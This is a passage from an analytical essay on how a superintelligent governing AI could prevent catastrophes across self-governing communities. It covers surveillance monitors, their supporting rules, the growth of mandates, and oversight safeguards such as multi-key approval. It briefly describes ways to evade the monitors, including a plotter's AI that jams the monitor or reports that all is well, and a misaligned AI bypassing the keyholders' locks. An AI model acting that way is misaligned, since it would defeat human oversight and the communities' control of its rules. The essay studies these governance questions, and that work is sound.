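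Anthropic also found that the trial's results depend on how a researcher words the question, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Such mistakes would matter more if the system were enforcing rules. If a sealed program flags a woman for building a weapon and then deletes the recording to protect her privacy, she has no evidence to prove it was wrong. She might reasonably want the right to open her own recording, even if nobody else may.

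### What a better monitor would still need

A superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes than these systems, and its mistakes could do much less harm. If it wrongly suspected someone, it could look more closely for a minute, see that the powder was flour, and forget about it. Then 800,000 false alarms a year would lead to brief checks that no one noticed rather than arrests.

A superintelligence couldn't judge what it didn't perceive. Two sealed rooms might give off the same heat, use the same electricity and receive the same deliveries, while monks meditate in one and somebody makes a plague in the other. If nothing outside the rooms differs, no amount of intelligence will tell them apart. So the miss rate can't be lower than the share of plotters who work unobserved. If one in 1,000 finds such a room, a monitor that interprets everything else perfectly will still miss 8 of the 8,000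 plotters.

A superintelligence could manage with fewer sensors than a human police force because it would infer more from each one, so the number of sensors is a poor measure of privacy. An AI that can tell from a grocery order that somebody is growing a pathogen can probably also tell who is pregnant and who has stopped believing in God. Limiting what the AI may infer would therefore protect people much more than removing cameras.

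The AI would also have to understand what it saw. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and people asking for help with a résumé. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material in translation requests. An archipelago would have many practices that are easy to misread. One island might stage mock executions at its spring festival, and another might pray every evening for the end of the world. To know that the prayer isn't a plan, the AI has to know the liturgy, who takes it literally, and how those people have behaved lately. It could learn all this, but a rule that requires such knowledge is a deep one.

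The monitor also can't work unless people are forbidden to evade it. If anyone can build a certain weapon at home, a single universal rule against building it requires several other rules.

| Supporting rule | What happens without it | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| No unmonitored room big enough to work in | Plotters use the room | Monasteries, and people whose religion forbids electronic devices |
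| No disabling or deceiving a sensor | Plotters cover the camera | Tinkerers and people who repair their own houses |
| No research into evading sensors | One clever person's method spreads to everybody | Scientists who want to test whether the monitor works |
| No system that can jam or imitate the monitor | A plotter's AI reports that all is well | Communities that want a strong AI of their own |
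| No travel beyond the sensors | Plotters go to sea | Sailors, hermits and people who want to settle somewhere new |

Each of these rules also needs enforcement, which can be done without adding more rules if an inspector comes whenever a sensor stops transmitting. Nobody then has to watch for people disabling their sensors. But if each person wears a sensor and it breaks once every ten years, 800 million will fail each year, or about 2 million a day, and the governing AI would have to check or replace every one before its owner could exploit the gap in monitoring. It could build machines to do that, but they would often be in people's homes.

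Controls on DNA need similar rules against unregistered machines and tampering, but those rules burden only people who own the machines. So the number of supporting rules matters less than how many people they bind, and they bind few people when the controlled material is scarce.

### The power to watch

A monitor built to check for one narrow thing could later be used to check for more. Bostrom's standby option, which is to build the system and leave most of it switched off, raises this worry. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant and that they used scrupulously for years. Sanchez warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the hands of people who misused it, "whether through panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own judgement.

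Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times could pre-empt a reckless one begun after the first attack, and so lower the overall risk of totalitarianism. He may be right about human governments, which pass bad laws in a panic. The argument is weaker for a governing AI, which doesn't panic and has less need to set up monitoring early.

A superintelligence that can put a sensor in every home within days always has the power to monitor people at home, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Communities can make that power harder to use by refusing the sensors, but they can't remove it.

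One option is to extend Bostrom's idea of independent permissions to any change in what the monitor looks for. Suppose seven communities each hold a key, and five keys are enough to approve a change. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 1 in 5,700. If each is also independently unavailable 5% of the time, at least five will be available more than 99% of the time. Requiring all seven keys would cut the chance of a corrupt approval to 1 in 10 million, but leave the system unable to respond about 30% of the time.

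The weak point is that the seven keyholders may not decide independently, because the same frightening news would reach them all at once, usually from the governing AI, which could be very persuasive. An aligned AI would respect the keys, but a misaligned one would be restrained only by locks it can't bypass, which human engineers may be unable to build.

If those safeguards fail, the mistake could last a very long time. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that totalitarian regimes have tended to end or soften because leaders die, their successors often believe in the system less, and people can see that foreigners live better. He argued that new technology and world government could remove these causes. A governing AI wouldn't die, and people would have no foreign countries to compare with their own.

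An archipelago keeps some of the second safeguard, because people can compare the islands and would soon notice if one had bad schools. But all the islands would have the same monitor, so nobody could see how people live without it. An exempt island would allow that comparison, but plotters would move there.

Even a monitor that nobody abuses may change how people behave. Jonathon Penney's "Chilling Effects" (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks publicized American surveillance, even though reading the articles was legal and the American government was very unlikely to prosecute anyone for it. The study can't fully rule out other reasons for the fall. It is also weak evidence of how people would react to a machine that they had watched behave well for decades, because they might stop thinking about it,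 as most people have stopped thinking about their phones.

That is less likely if the monitor makes visible mistakes, and some of the speech it would discourage is unusually valuable. Someone who discovers that the sensors can't tell a certain church service from a bomb workshop has found a flaw that all the islands need to hear about. She has also found a way to hide a bomb workshop, so publishing the flaw would be a crime under the ban on research into evasion.

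## How narrow mandates have grown

Narrow mandates have grown in at least three ways. Judges and legislators have reinterpreted a power over spillovers until it covered almost anything. Inspectors have missed something dangerous and received deeper access afterwards. People have asked an authority that did well in one field to take on another. Partly because of these differences, the historical record is more mixed than critics of central government suggest when they warn that officials will stretch any power they receive. If officials always do, it hardly matters how short the first list of universal rules is.

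### Wheat, guns and marijuana

The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states. James Madison called the federal powers "few and defined". One of them, the power to regulate commerce "among the several States", works much like a universal rule on spillovers because it lets the centre act when one state's business affects another's. Chief Justice John Marshall read this power broadly in 1824, but he also said that a list of powers implies something left off it, which must be the purely internal commerce of a state.

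The Supreme Court later protected that internal commerce by distinguishing direct effects from indirect ones. In 1935 it struck down federal rules on a local business's hours and wages because these affected interstate commerce only indirectly. The justices feared that without the distinction the country would have a completely centralized government. Two years later the Court abandoned the distinction and called the matter a question of degree.

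The new approach went furthest in the Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). To keep wheat prices up, the government had allotted Roscoe Filburn, who ran a small farm in Ohio, 11.1 acres of wheat. He sowed 23, harvested 239 bushels from the extra land, and owed a penalty of $117.11. He usually sold part of his wheat, fed part to his animals and ground some into flour for his own kitchen. The Court held that Congress could regulate even the wheat that never left the farm, because a farmer who grows his own doesn't buy any. All the farmers like Filburn together had a significant effect on the price, even though his own was trivial.

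Adding up small effects makes sense for a harm like carbon emissions, but designers of an archipelago should worry about the kind of harm the Court was adding up. Filburn's wheat affected other farmers only by lowering the price of theirs, and a price effect usually gives outsiders no claim. A rule that excluded price effects would not have applied to him, no matter how many farmers did the same.

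The Constitution gave Congress power over commerce, so it was natural for the Court to look at prices. Filburn may even have gained from the scheme, since participating farmers received about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents. Growers had also approved the quotas, with 81% of those who voted in favor.

According to Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn*, more than fifty years passed before the Supreme Court again struck down a major federal law for exceeding the commerce power. It did so in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Federal agents had charged Alfonso Lopez, a senior at a San Antonio high school, under a 1990 law against guns near schools after he brought a handgun to school. The government argued that guns cause crime, that crime raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened students learn less and become less productive workers. The justices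 rejected this argument by five votes to four, refusing to "pile inference upon inference" because accepting it would have let Congress regulate almost anything.

Congress soon got around the limit. In 1996 it passed the ban again, this time only for guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it. Most guns qualify because they have crossed a state line at some point.

The Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) then returned to crops that people grow for themselves. California let patients use marijuana, and Diane Monson grew hers at home. Federal agents cut down her plants after a three-hour standoff with local officers, according to SCOTUSblog. She and another patient, Angel Raich, sued and lost by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote that the Court needn't decide whether home-grown marijuana really affected the national market, only whether Congress had a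 rational basis for thinking so. Justice Scalia, who had voted for the limit in 1995, gave a different reason. He said Congress may regulate local activity that isn't economic at all if a wider scheme of regulation needs it, which is the legal form of a supporting rule.

Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that nobody had ever bought or sold this marijuana or carried it across a state line, and that if Congress could regulate it, "then it can regulate virtually anything". That was a slight exaggeration, since in 2012 five justices agreed that the commerce power doesn't let Congress make people buy health insurance, though the Court upheld the penalty for going without it under Congress's taxing power. But the clause's wording did not change over those two centuries.

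### Inspectors and the building next door

Nuclear inspections grew differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began with narrow agreements that stopped countries from misusing particular materials or equipment that others had supplied. Later agreements also covered technology that countries had developed themselves (Mayhew 2023). Under those agreements, inspectors mainly checked that nothing a country had declared was missing.

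Iraq had signed such an agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running an extensive secret weapons programme. Annual inspections of its declared facilities had almost entirely missed the programme, because checking that the declared uranium was all there couldn't reveal undeclared uranium. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to ones the inspectors were visiting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the negotiations that followed.

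The agency took the measures its existing agreements allowed, such as testing dust and other samples for traces of undeclared work. Other measures required new legal authority, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and let inspectors into places it hasn't declared as holding nuclear material, often at a day's notice.

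The inspections kept the same narrow subject throughout but went deeper, and for good reason, because a secret bomb programme was what they were supposed to find. Pressure to deepen them has continued. A paper from the Australian foreign ministry, DFAT, suggested that inspectors might need still stronger authority, an "AP Plus", in countries that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

The need for consent has slowed this growth. The protocol is voluntary, and according to the IAEA it was in force in 141 states by March 2023, 26 years after the board approved it. Iran applied it for a few years, then stopped. Deeper access has also sometimes allowed lighter routine checks, because the agency inspects declared material less often in countries where it has concluded that nothing is hidden. A community that let the governing AI look around once might reasonably ask for lighter routine checks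 too.

### From coal to nearly everything

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas described how the success of common rules in one field creates demand for them in the next. He called this spillover, though he didn't mean harm to outsiders. In the early 1950s, six European countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Once coal and steel could cross borders freely, differences in freight rates, taxes and wages began to matter more, so people wanted common rules on those too. Companies and trade unions learned to take their requests to the new authority instead of their own governments. In 1957 the six countries agreed to create a common market for most goods.

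Haas's theory predicted this better than what came next. The French parliament had already rejected a European army in 1954, and in 1965 President de Gaulle kept his ministers away from meetings for about seven months to resist majority voting. By the 1970s Haas thought the theory had become obsolete. European integration later sped up again, but each large step required a treaty that every government had to sign. So governments could still refuse common rules even when there was real demand for them.

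### Communities that tried to do without rulers

Some online communities were founded in the hope of having no central authority, which makes them a harder test of whether mandates grow than governments that wanted power from the start. Grimmelmann and Sobel argue in *No Mods, No Masters* that this hope is a mirage, because any large community has disputes that somebody must settle, and only a bureaucracy can settle thousands of them. They compare the way communities keep developing bureaucracies to the way unrelated crustaceans have repeatedly evolved into the shape of a crab.

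Online moderation provides several examples. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann 2015) recounts how the *Los Angeles Times* let any reader edit an editorial on the Iraq War in 2005. It opened on a Friday, and by Sunday vandals had filled it with obscenities and pornography. The social network Parler attracted users in 2020 by promising not to censor them, but within weeks it was removing posts that were obscene or merely rude. Facebook's first moderators worked largely from gut feeling. By 2024 its parent company, Meta, reported that about 15,000 people were reviewing content.

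People have overruled a fixed rule even when it was written into software. The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016, stated in its terms that its code was the final authority. When someone used a flaw in the code to take tens of millions of dollars, most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the record to undo the transfer. A minority refused and kept the original version running. Both sides got their way because they could split, which communities under one governing AI couldn't do.

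Most of this growth happened inside single communities, and an archipelago design would leave those matters to local rules. Reddit is a better comparison, because its users run their own communities under a few rules for the whole site. In 2020 the company rewrote those rules and closed about 2,000 communities. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has no central rules. Each server has moderators, and when the far-right network Gab joined in 2019, many of the other servers cut off contact with it. Cutting off contact works well against unwanted messages, but an island can't keep out a neighbour's virus that way.

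Monteiro (2026), in *Platform Federalism*, proposes a middle course in which user communities would have the main authority over content rules and ranking, while the platform would keep a short list of powers and could act against communities that broke certain rules. The communities and the platform would set the boundary between their powers by collective bargaining. Nobody has tried this at scale, but it would at least stop the platform from redrawing the boundary on its own, as Reddit could.

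### Mandates that stayed on their subject

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a mandate that grew while staying almost entirely on its original subject. It began with eight chemicals that damage the ozone layer and now covers nearly a hundred. Its members can decide by a two-thirds vote to phase out a listed chemical faster, and the decision binds even those who voted against it, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The one exception to the subject came in 2016, when members added hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. They had a fairly good reason, since companies had adopted these gases largely because the protocol banned the old ones.

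Central authorities don't always use the powers they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member demanded one, although several accused others of cheating. Governments had reason to fear retaliation, and an inspection that found nothing would have helped a guilty country. The mandate still grew in 2018, when members voted, over Russia's objections, to let the treaty's organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

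European governments have tried to restrain the European Union by law. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the Union may act outside its exclusive fields only where member states can't achieve an aim well enough themselves and the Union could do it better. Under the principle of proportionality, it may do no more than the aim requires. Subsidiarity has been a weak limit. The EU's Court of Justice has apparently never struck down a law for breaching it alone, and national parliaments have raised enough objections to force a formal review only three times. Judges are understandably reluctant to tell legislators who would do a job better. Proportionality has had more effect. In 2014 the court annulled a law that made companies keep records of nearly everybody's phone calls and internet connections, because it intruded on people who had no link to any crime.

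The blog post *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that danger is a reason to keep a mandate narrow. If activists used the nuclear inspectors to promote feminism in Iran, the blogger writes, the result would be "not a feminist Iran but a nuclear Iran". This argument is good for an agency that depends on cooperation, but much weaker for a governing AI, which would keep its access to every laboratory even if the people it governed came to resent it.

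### Which pressures a governing AI would face

Ambitious officials play a small part in these cases. Farmers voted for wheat quotas, inspectors needed access because Iraq had deceived them, and companies asked Europe's coal authority for help. The usual explanation for growing governments is that officials want bigger budgets and better careers. An aligned AI would want neither, but people would still ask it to do more.

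People would probably ask for more because the governing AI would be good at its job. Once it had ended war, they would ask why it allowed poverty on one island and cruel schools on another. In Europe, a single government could block a wider mandate by refusing to sign. If a majority of communities could widen the AI's mandate, the minority could only hope that the AI refused, and an AI built to give people what they want might find that difficult. Its goals would therefore have to include respecting the limit itself.

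Ambiguous wording would also be dangerous. The justices in *Lopez* could dismiss the claim that a handgun at a school affects the national economy because the causal chain was speculative, but a superintelligence might trace that chain and report that the effect was real. So the rule would have to exclude whole kinds of effect, such as lower prices, stronger competition and moral outrage, whatever their size.

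Gaps in enforcement would remain too, since any rule about declared laboratories gives someone a reason to build an undeclared one. Human inspectors learned about the building next door from a war, while a governing AI would foresee the problem. It might therefore ask at the outset for all the access that human inspectors acquired over decades. That would be more honest than expanding its access gradually, and communities could consider everything the rule required before agreeing to it. But they would be agreeing to extensive access based on a forecast, without a case like Iraq to show them that it was necessary.

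### Fixed text, expiry dates and the burden of proof

The simplest safeguard is to fix the text of the rules, but the commerce clause shows that this achieves little if their meaning can change. A governing AI could do better by asking the drafters, before the rules took effect, to decide thousands of hypothetical cases, including one like Filburn's wheat, and then treating their answers as part of the text.

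A fixed list can miss dangers that none of its drafters imagined. A list of forbidden organisms written in 1990 would have left out mirror bacteria, and the AI would have to either leave the gap or stretch the rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, while tying routine inspections to lists of particular chemicals. The Novichok nerve agents were therefore already illegal when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although members didn't add them to the lists until the following year. A universal ban could likewise be broad while its monitoring is limited to a list.

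Expiry dates help keep rules from accumulating. If communities add one universal rule every five years and never repeal any, they will have 200 after a thousand years, but if each rule lasts 50 years on average, the number levels off at about ten. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date and then renewed them repeatedly. But in 2015 the deadline helped end the bulk collection of phone records, and in 2020 the power officials had used for it lapsed.

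Expiry dates are risky for bans on permanent dangers. If a ban on engineered plagues comes up for renewal every ten years and has a 90% chance of passing each time, it has only about a 35% chance of lasting a century. A patient group could prepare for the lapse. It seems safer to keep such bans in force until communities repeal them and put expiry dates only on the monitoring, though plotters could still wait for the monitoring to lapse.

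Another safeguard is to make whoever wants a new rule prove that it is needed. Europe's experience suggests asking whether there is a definite danger to outsiders, and whether any shallower rule would prevent it. Asking whether the centre would do better is a poor test for a governing AI, because the answer would nearly always be yes. The communities, or judges they choose, would have to decide whether the AI had made its case.

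Proof takes time, and a catastrophe could happen first. An emergency rule could take effect at once and expire after, say, 90 days, but emergency rules tend to be renewed. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The president holds the emergency powers and also decides whether to keep them. Under a governing AI, the communities could decide instead, with a larger majority required for each renewal. They would sometimes vote down a rule that was protecting them, most likely when the AI couldn't explain the danger without teaching people how to cause it.

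## How much local variety catastrophe prevention leaves

A mandate to prevent catastrophes might leave communities with very little self-government even if nobody ever widened it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some catastrophes can start in any community.
2. Preventing them requires monitoring inside every community.
3. Monitoring needs supporting rules, and the enforcer has to judge what it sees.
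4. A community that lives under all this no longer governs itself.

If all four claims are true, any archipelago that is safe from catastrophe is in effect under one government that controls much of life on every island, and the islands differ only superficially.

### From one deep rule to a uniform life

Most catastrophes could start on only a few islands, because they need materials or laboratories that the others would lack. Only something like Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons, which may not be possible, would let a catastrophe start anywhere.

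Even if they are, the governing AI might not have to look inside every community. Bostrom notes that how well police could intercept an attacker depends on how long the preparations take, how easy they are to observe, and whether they look different from things people want to allow. The AI could use satellites to spot a weapon that took a year and a large furnace to build, but it would have to monitor kitchens to catch one that took an afternoon and looked like baking. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) considers a cheap "doomsday device" that a superintelligence might help people discover, and lists central control of the dangerous technology as an alternative to monitoring.

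Where monitoring is necessary, other rules follow from it. Nobody may build a room without sensors or study how to fool the sensors, and the AI has to decide whether a strange ceremony is dangerous.

The argument goes wrong because governing one subject deeply doesn't require governing every subject uniformly. A health inspector may enter any restaurant kitchen in a city without warning and open every fridge. The city still has Ethiopian, Korean and vegan restaurants, because he is looking for rats and spoiled meat and has no say over the rest of the menu. A few dishes do disappear, such as those made with raw blood, and a restaurant that served nothing else would have to close. A deep rule against mass-casualty weapons would affect islands in much the same way, so most could carry on but a few could not.

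The blogger unifixion gives a similar reply to people who say nuclear weapons and AI make an archipelago impossible. Most Americans accept that nobody may publish detailed instructions for building a nuclear weapon, and they still insist on free speech in other areas. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks autonomy is all or nothing, but it doesn't show how much autonomy would be left.

Some philosophers would defend the argument with a republican definition of freedom, which Philip Pettit has done most to develop. On this view, people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. An island with a sensor in every room would likewise be at the enforcer's mercy, whatever the enforcer did with the recordings. But by that standard the islands lost their freedom before anyone installed a sensor, because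 a superintelligence strong enough to stop every war could already do what it liked to them. Pettit thinks a power doesn't dominate people who control how it is used, so a republican should care most about whether the communities control the AI's rules. Sensors make that control more important, but the communities could still have it.

Monitoring could also wear down autonomy without anyone noticing. *Digital whiplash* describes digital surveillance as a long-term threat to autonomy that human minds are badly suited to recognise, partly because it has few if any perceptible signs. A monitor that rarely made visible mistakes would be especially hard to notice. If somebody used the information it collected to steer people, those who had forgotten about the monitor would be the least likely to object.

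### Five communities

How much a community loses to catastrophe prevention depends on what its members moved there to do. Suppose five island communities live under a universal rule against weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In the lighter version, the governing AI tracks scarce materials, screens DNA orders and inspects the few laboratories that could make such weapons. In the heavier version, someone has found a weapon that anyone can make at home, so every room has a sensor with a sealed program that reports only signs of that weapon.

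| Community | What it loses under the weapons ban alone | What it loses under full monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all surveillance | Advanced laboratories, unless it admits inspectors | Its whole purpose |
| Rejects modern devices | Almost nothing | Homes and churches without devices |
| Devoted to unrestricted science | A few projects, and its founding principle | Research into how the sensors fail |
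| Keeps arms as a way of life | Only weapons that could cause mass casualties | Privacy in its workshops |
| Ordinary religious town | Nothing | Confession that nobody else can hear |

The island that rejects all surveillance could live with the lighter version if the checks took place at ports and DNA suppliers, though its strictest members might object even to a customs officer opening crates. It would probably do without a microbiology laboratory, and its doctors would send samples to a neighbouring island. Under full monitoring, the AI would have nothing to offer these people. They object to being watched, even by a sensor that never reports anything. Leaving wouldn't help, because every other island would have the same sensors.

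The ban would hardly affect the island without modern devices, since nobody can engineer a plague without them. How full monitoring would affect the islanders depends on why they reject devices. Many Old Order Amish in America keep telephones out of their houses but share one in a shed by the road, which suggests that they mind what a telephone does to family life more than the telephone itself. People like that might accept sensors outside their walls if these worked well enough. The AI could also hide sensors too small to see, but then it would be deceiving the people it had promised to protect.

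The scientists lose the most under the lighter version, because their charter puts no question off limits, though they might keep 99% of their projects. Nielsen long believed something close to this charter, that people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications, banning leaded petrol, for example, but not the basic research behind it. The vulnerable world hypothesis has led him to doubt that the principle should hold forever. He also admits that he feels drawn to proving that an easy recipe for catastrophe exists, and quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" of nuclear weapons. An archipelago would gather the people who feel this most strongly on one island, where they would encourage one another but would also be easier to watch than among everyone else.

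The armed island keeps its rifles, because the rule covers only weapons that could kill on a large scale. Under full monitoring, people who mix gunpowder or load their own cartridges would set off the most false alarms in the archipelago, because their work looks the most like bomb-making. Some of them might also own guns as protection against tyranny. Rifles wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence, so the islanders lost that protection when the governing AI took power, long before it installed sensors.

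Most communities would probably resemble the religious town. Full monitoring wouldn't change its laws, school or Sunday services, but it would put a sensor in the confessional. Believers think only God and the priest hear their confessions, and with a sensor there, that would no longer be quite true.

The town's elders might create a bigger problem by asking the AI to report adultery, since sensors that can detect a bomb can detect that too. In Tegmark's sector system, the AI does enforce local rules. If the governing AI agreed to do the same, the town could become far stricter than it had ever been, because people could no longer break its rules in secret. Bostrom counts the loss of anonymity for people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives among the drawbacks of surveillance. A universal rule should therefore forbid the AI to use its catastrophe sensors to enforce local rules. Communities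 would then have to solve burglaries themselves, and would lose most of the savings on police and courts that Bostrom expects from surveillance.

Under full monitoring, the five islands would still differ in worship, marriage, property and food, but the first two would have lost what made them different from the others.

### Grading autonomy by hazard

Biologists already match precautions to danger. At biosafety level 1, they can work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits or cabinets, in buildings that filter outgoing air. An archipelago design could grade whole communities in a similar way. An island without devices would get a customs check, while an island with machines that print DNA would get an inspector for them. Checks would increase only when a community acquired more dangerous tools.

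This would let communities gain privacy by giving up technology, but the loss could be serious. The island that rejects surveillance might have no laboratory that could identify an outbreak or make a vaccine. The governing AI could reduce the loss by treating patients elsewhere and sending finished medicines, though the islanders would then depend on the AI they moved away to avoid.

Nuclear inspectors have tried grading their checks by hazard, and their experience shows how this can fail. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends many of the usual checks. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, explain that the 1974 version also suspended the initial report of nuclear material and the inspections that might have shown whether a country qualified. The International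 Atomic Energy Agency accepted a country's claim to qualify unless it had information that cast doubt on it.

According to the IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*, the agency's board agreed in June 2005 that this was a weakness and then changed the protocol, which was in force with 76 states. The Arms Control Association reports that the new version requires an initial report, lets inspectors check it, and is closed to countries that have a nuclear facility or plan to build one. In 2020, the IAEA's director wrote to 31 countries that still had the old version, asking them to replace or cancel it. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could draw conclusions about nuclear material in 175 of 190 states that year. The other 15 still had the old protocol.

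The enforcer has to check that a community has no dangerous tools before it can safely ignore it, and check again when the community might have acquired some. A governing AI could do this quickly, without waiting twenty years for the last signatures. The checks could also be brief, since confirming that a village has no laboratory takes far less access than supervising one. But grading oversight by risk no longer helps once people can make a weapon from household goods, because every community is then in the highest grade.

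### Letting communities choose the method

A performance standard sets a required result and lets each community choose the method. Bostrom implicitly allows one even for a disease that could kill billions, since he would accept any method that prevented misuse reliably enough.

The island without devices might try to meet the standard by never letting anyone work alone. The American military similarly requires at least two authorised people to be present around nuclear weapons. If one islander in a million were a plotter and the elders paired people at random, both members of a pair would be plotters about once in a trillion pairings. But people would rather work with a brother or a friend, and plotters recruit their friends, so such pairs would be more common than that. The members of Aum Shinrikyo, for example, worked together on their weapons.

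This method also relies on neighbours instead of a machine to do the monitoring. A sealed program can delete everything it records except evidence of a weapon, while a neighbour remembers who drinks and who skipped prayers. A close religious community might not mind, because its members already know such things about each other. For people who want privacy, it would be worse than the sensor.

The main difficulty is checking the result, because a plague that hasn't happened can't be measured the way smoke at a town's boundary can. The AI would have to judge each community's method instead, which the standard was meant to avoid. Tests can mislead too. Volkswagen passed American exhaust tests for years with software that recognised a test and cut emissions only while it lasted. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A demanding enough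 standard may also leave the sensors as the only method that meets it, and communities would then have no choice of method.

### Moving the dangerous work elsewhere

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American committee's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, concluded that inspection couldn't be the main safeguard while nations ran their own atomic industries, because inspectors alone couldn't police the resulting rivalry. It proposed giving only an international authority the legal right to do a few intrinsically dangerous things, such as producing bomb material. It rejected a monopoly on everything atomic, which would have disrupted too much of industry, and left research on applications largely to national and private groups.

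An archipelago could do the same with a few licensed laboratories, open to scientists from every island. All work on the most dangerous microbes would take place there, so the AI would have little reason to inspect other laboratories closely. It would also need less discretion, because doing such work anywhere else would be an offence whatever the scientists intended. The scientists' island could send its boldest researchers to the licensed laboratories, although they would have to work under supervision.

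The drawback is that whoever runs the sites decides which projects go ahead. Communities would also lose their own experts who could check the AI's claims about a danger, unless they kept some scientists at the sites for that purpose.

Smallpox is probably the closest real test of restricting a dangerous technology to licensed sites. In 1978, a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a university laboratory. Countries then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and the World Health Organization now authorises only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the virus. No outbreak has followed. But in 2014, workers found forgotten vials in a government building near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. A few years later, Canadian scientists announced that they had made a related virus, horsepox, from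 mail-order DNA. A superintelligence could probably find old vials, but restricting a virus to licensed sites stops working when people can make it elsewhere.

The enforcer can also draw the line between safe and dangerous work in the wrong place. The 1946 committee hoped that producers could "denature" plutonium so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb, which turned out to be much too optimistic. Nobody tested the rest of the plan, because the Soviet Union rejected the revised version that the United States presented to the United Nations.

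### Living with some risk

Any of these methods would still leave some risk of disaster, so communities could decide how much to accept. A community might keep sensors out of private homes and accept a small risk that somebody is building a weapon in one.

The case for doing so is that monitoring has dangers of its own. In a 2008 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for another thousand or more. He also argued that turning to world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily help bring about this greater threat. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts an inescapable dystopia of this kind as an existential risk, even though humanity would survive it.

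Suppose monitoring every home raised the risk of a lasting totalitarian world government over the next thousand years from Caplan's 5% to 6%, and that such a government would be as bad as the catastrophe the monitoring prevented. The monitoring would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of catastrophe over the same period by more than about 1 percentage point, or 1 in 100,000 each year. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely. Caplan called his figure a guess, and an aligned AI would be less likely than a human government to turn into a tyranny. The calculation still gives a reason to leave homes alone when a home-made weapon is only a remote possibility.

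Communities could also exempt a few islands and monitor the rest. Consider an island of 5,000 people that refuses sensors and admits no newcomers, so that plotters can't move there. If people live for 80 years, about 62 are born on the island each year. If one in every million people born is undeterrable, one would be born there about every 16,000 years. But across a thousand such islands, one would be born every 16 years. Exemptions therefore add little risk only while they are rare, and somebody has to ration them. Exempt islands would owe something to the others, which would bear part of the risk and get none of the privacy. If every community kept its homes private, none would owe the others compensation, since each would gain about as much as it gave up.

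People might abandon this approach after its first failure. If a home-made plague killed a hundred million people, the survivors would probably demand sensors everywhere and design the system in a panic. Communities that meant to accept the risk would have to decide beforehand what they would do after a disaster, and then keep to that decision while grieving.

### A temporary guardian

Some people would accept strong global oversight if it were temporary. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to safely create something far more intelligent. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. *Should Humanity Build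 a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers an AI Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

Goertzel, an AI researcher who says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, concedes that the idea of an AI Nanny is odious. He finds government odious too, but thinks people came to need it as their numbers and technology grew. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets people do more damage with less skill and money, and that humans will become less and less able to keep watch. He also thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. He wants its oversight to be temporary because he considers permanent limits on new technology undesirable.

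According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that such a system would be harder to build than Goertzel suggested, because making it safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. This matters less if the governing AI is already aligned. But Goertzel expected the oversight to end because people would use the time to learn how to build a safe superintelligence, and that reason no longer applies if the AI is aligned. Communities would need another reason to expect an end, such as a defence that the AI expected to finish within thirty years.

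The time limit is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The AI Nanny's successor would be more powerful and might monitor people just as closely. Goertzel suggests people could launch the AI Nanny again if they hadn't solved the hard problems after 200 years. He replies only "Oops" to his own scenario in which someone discovers a fatal flaw shortly after it takes over, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

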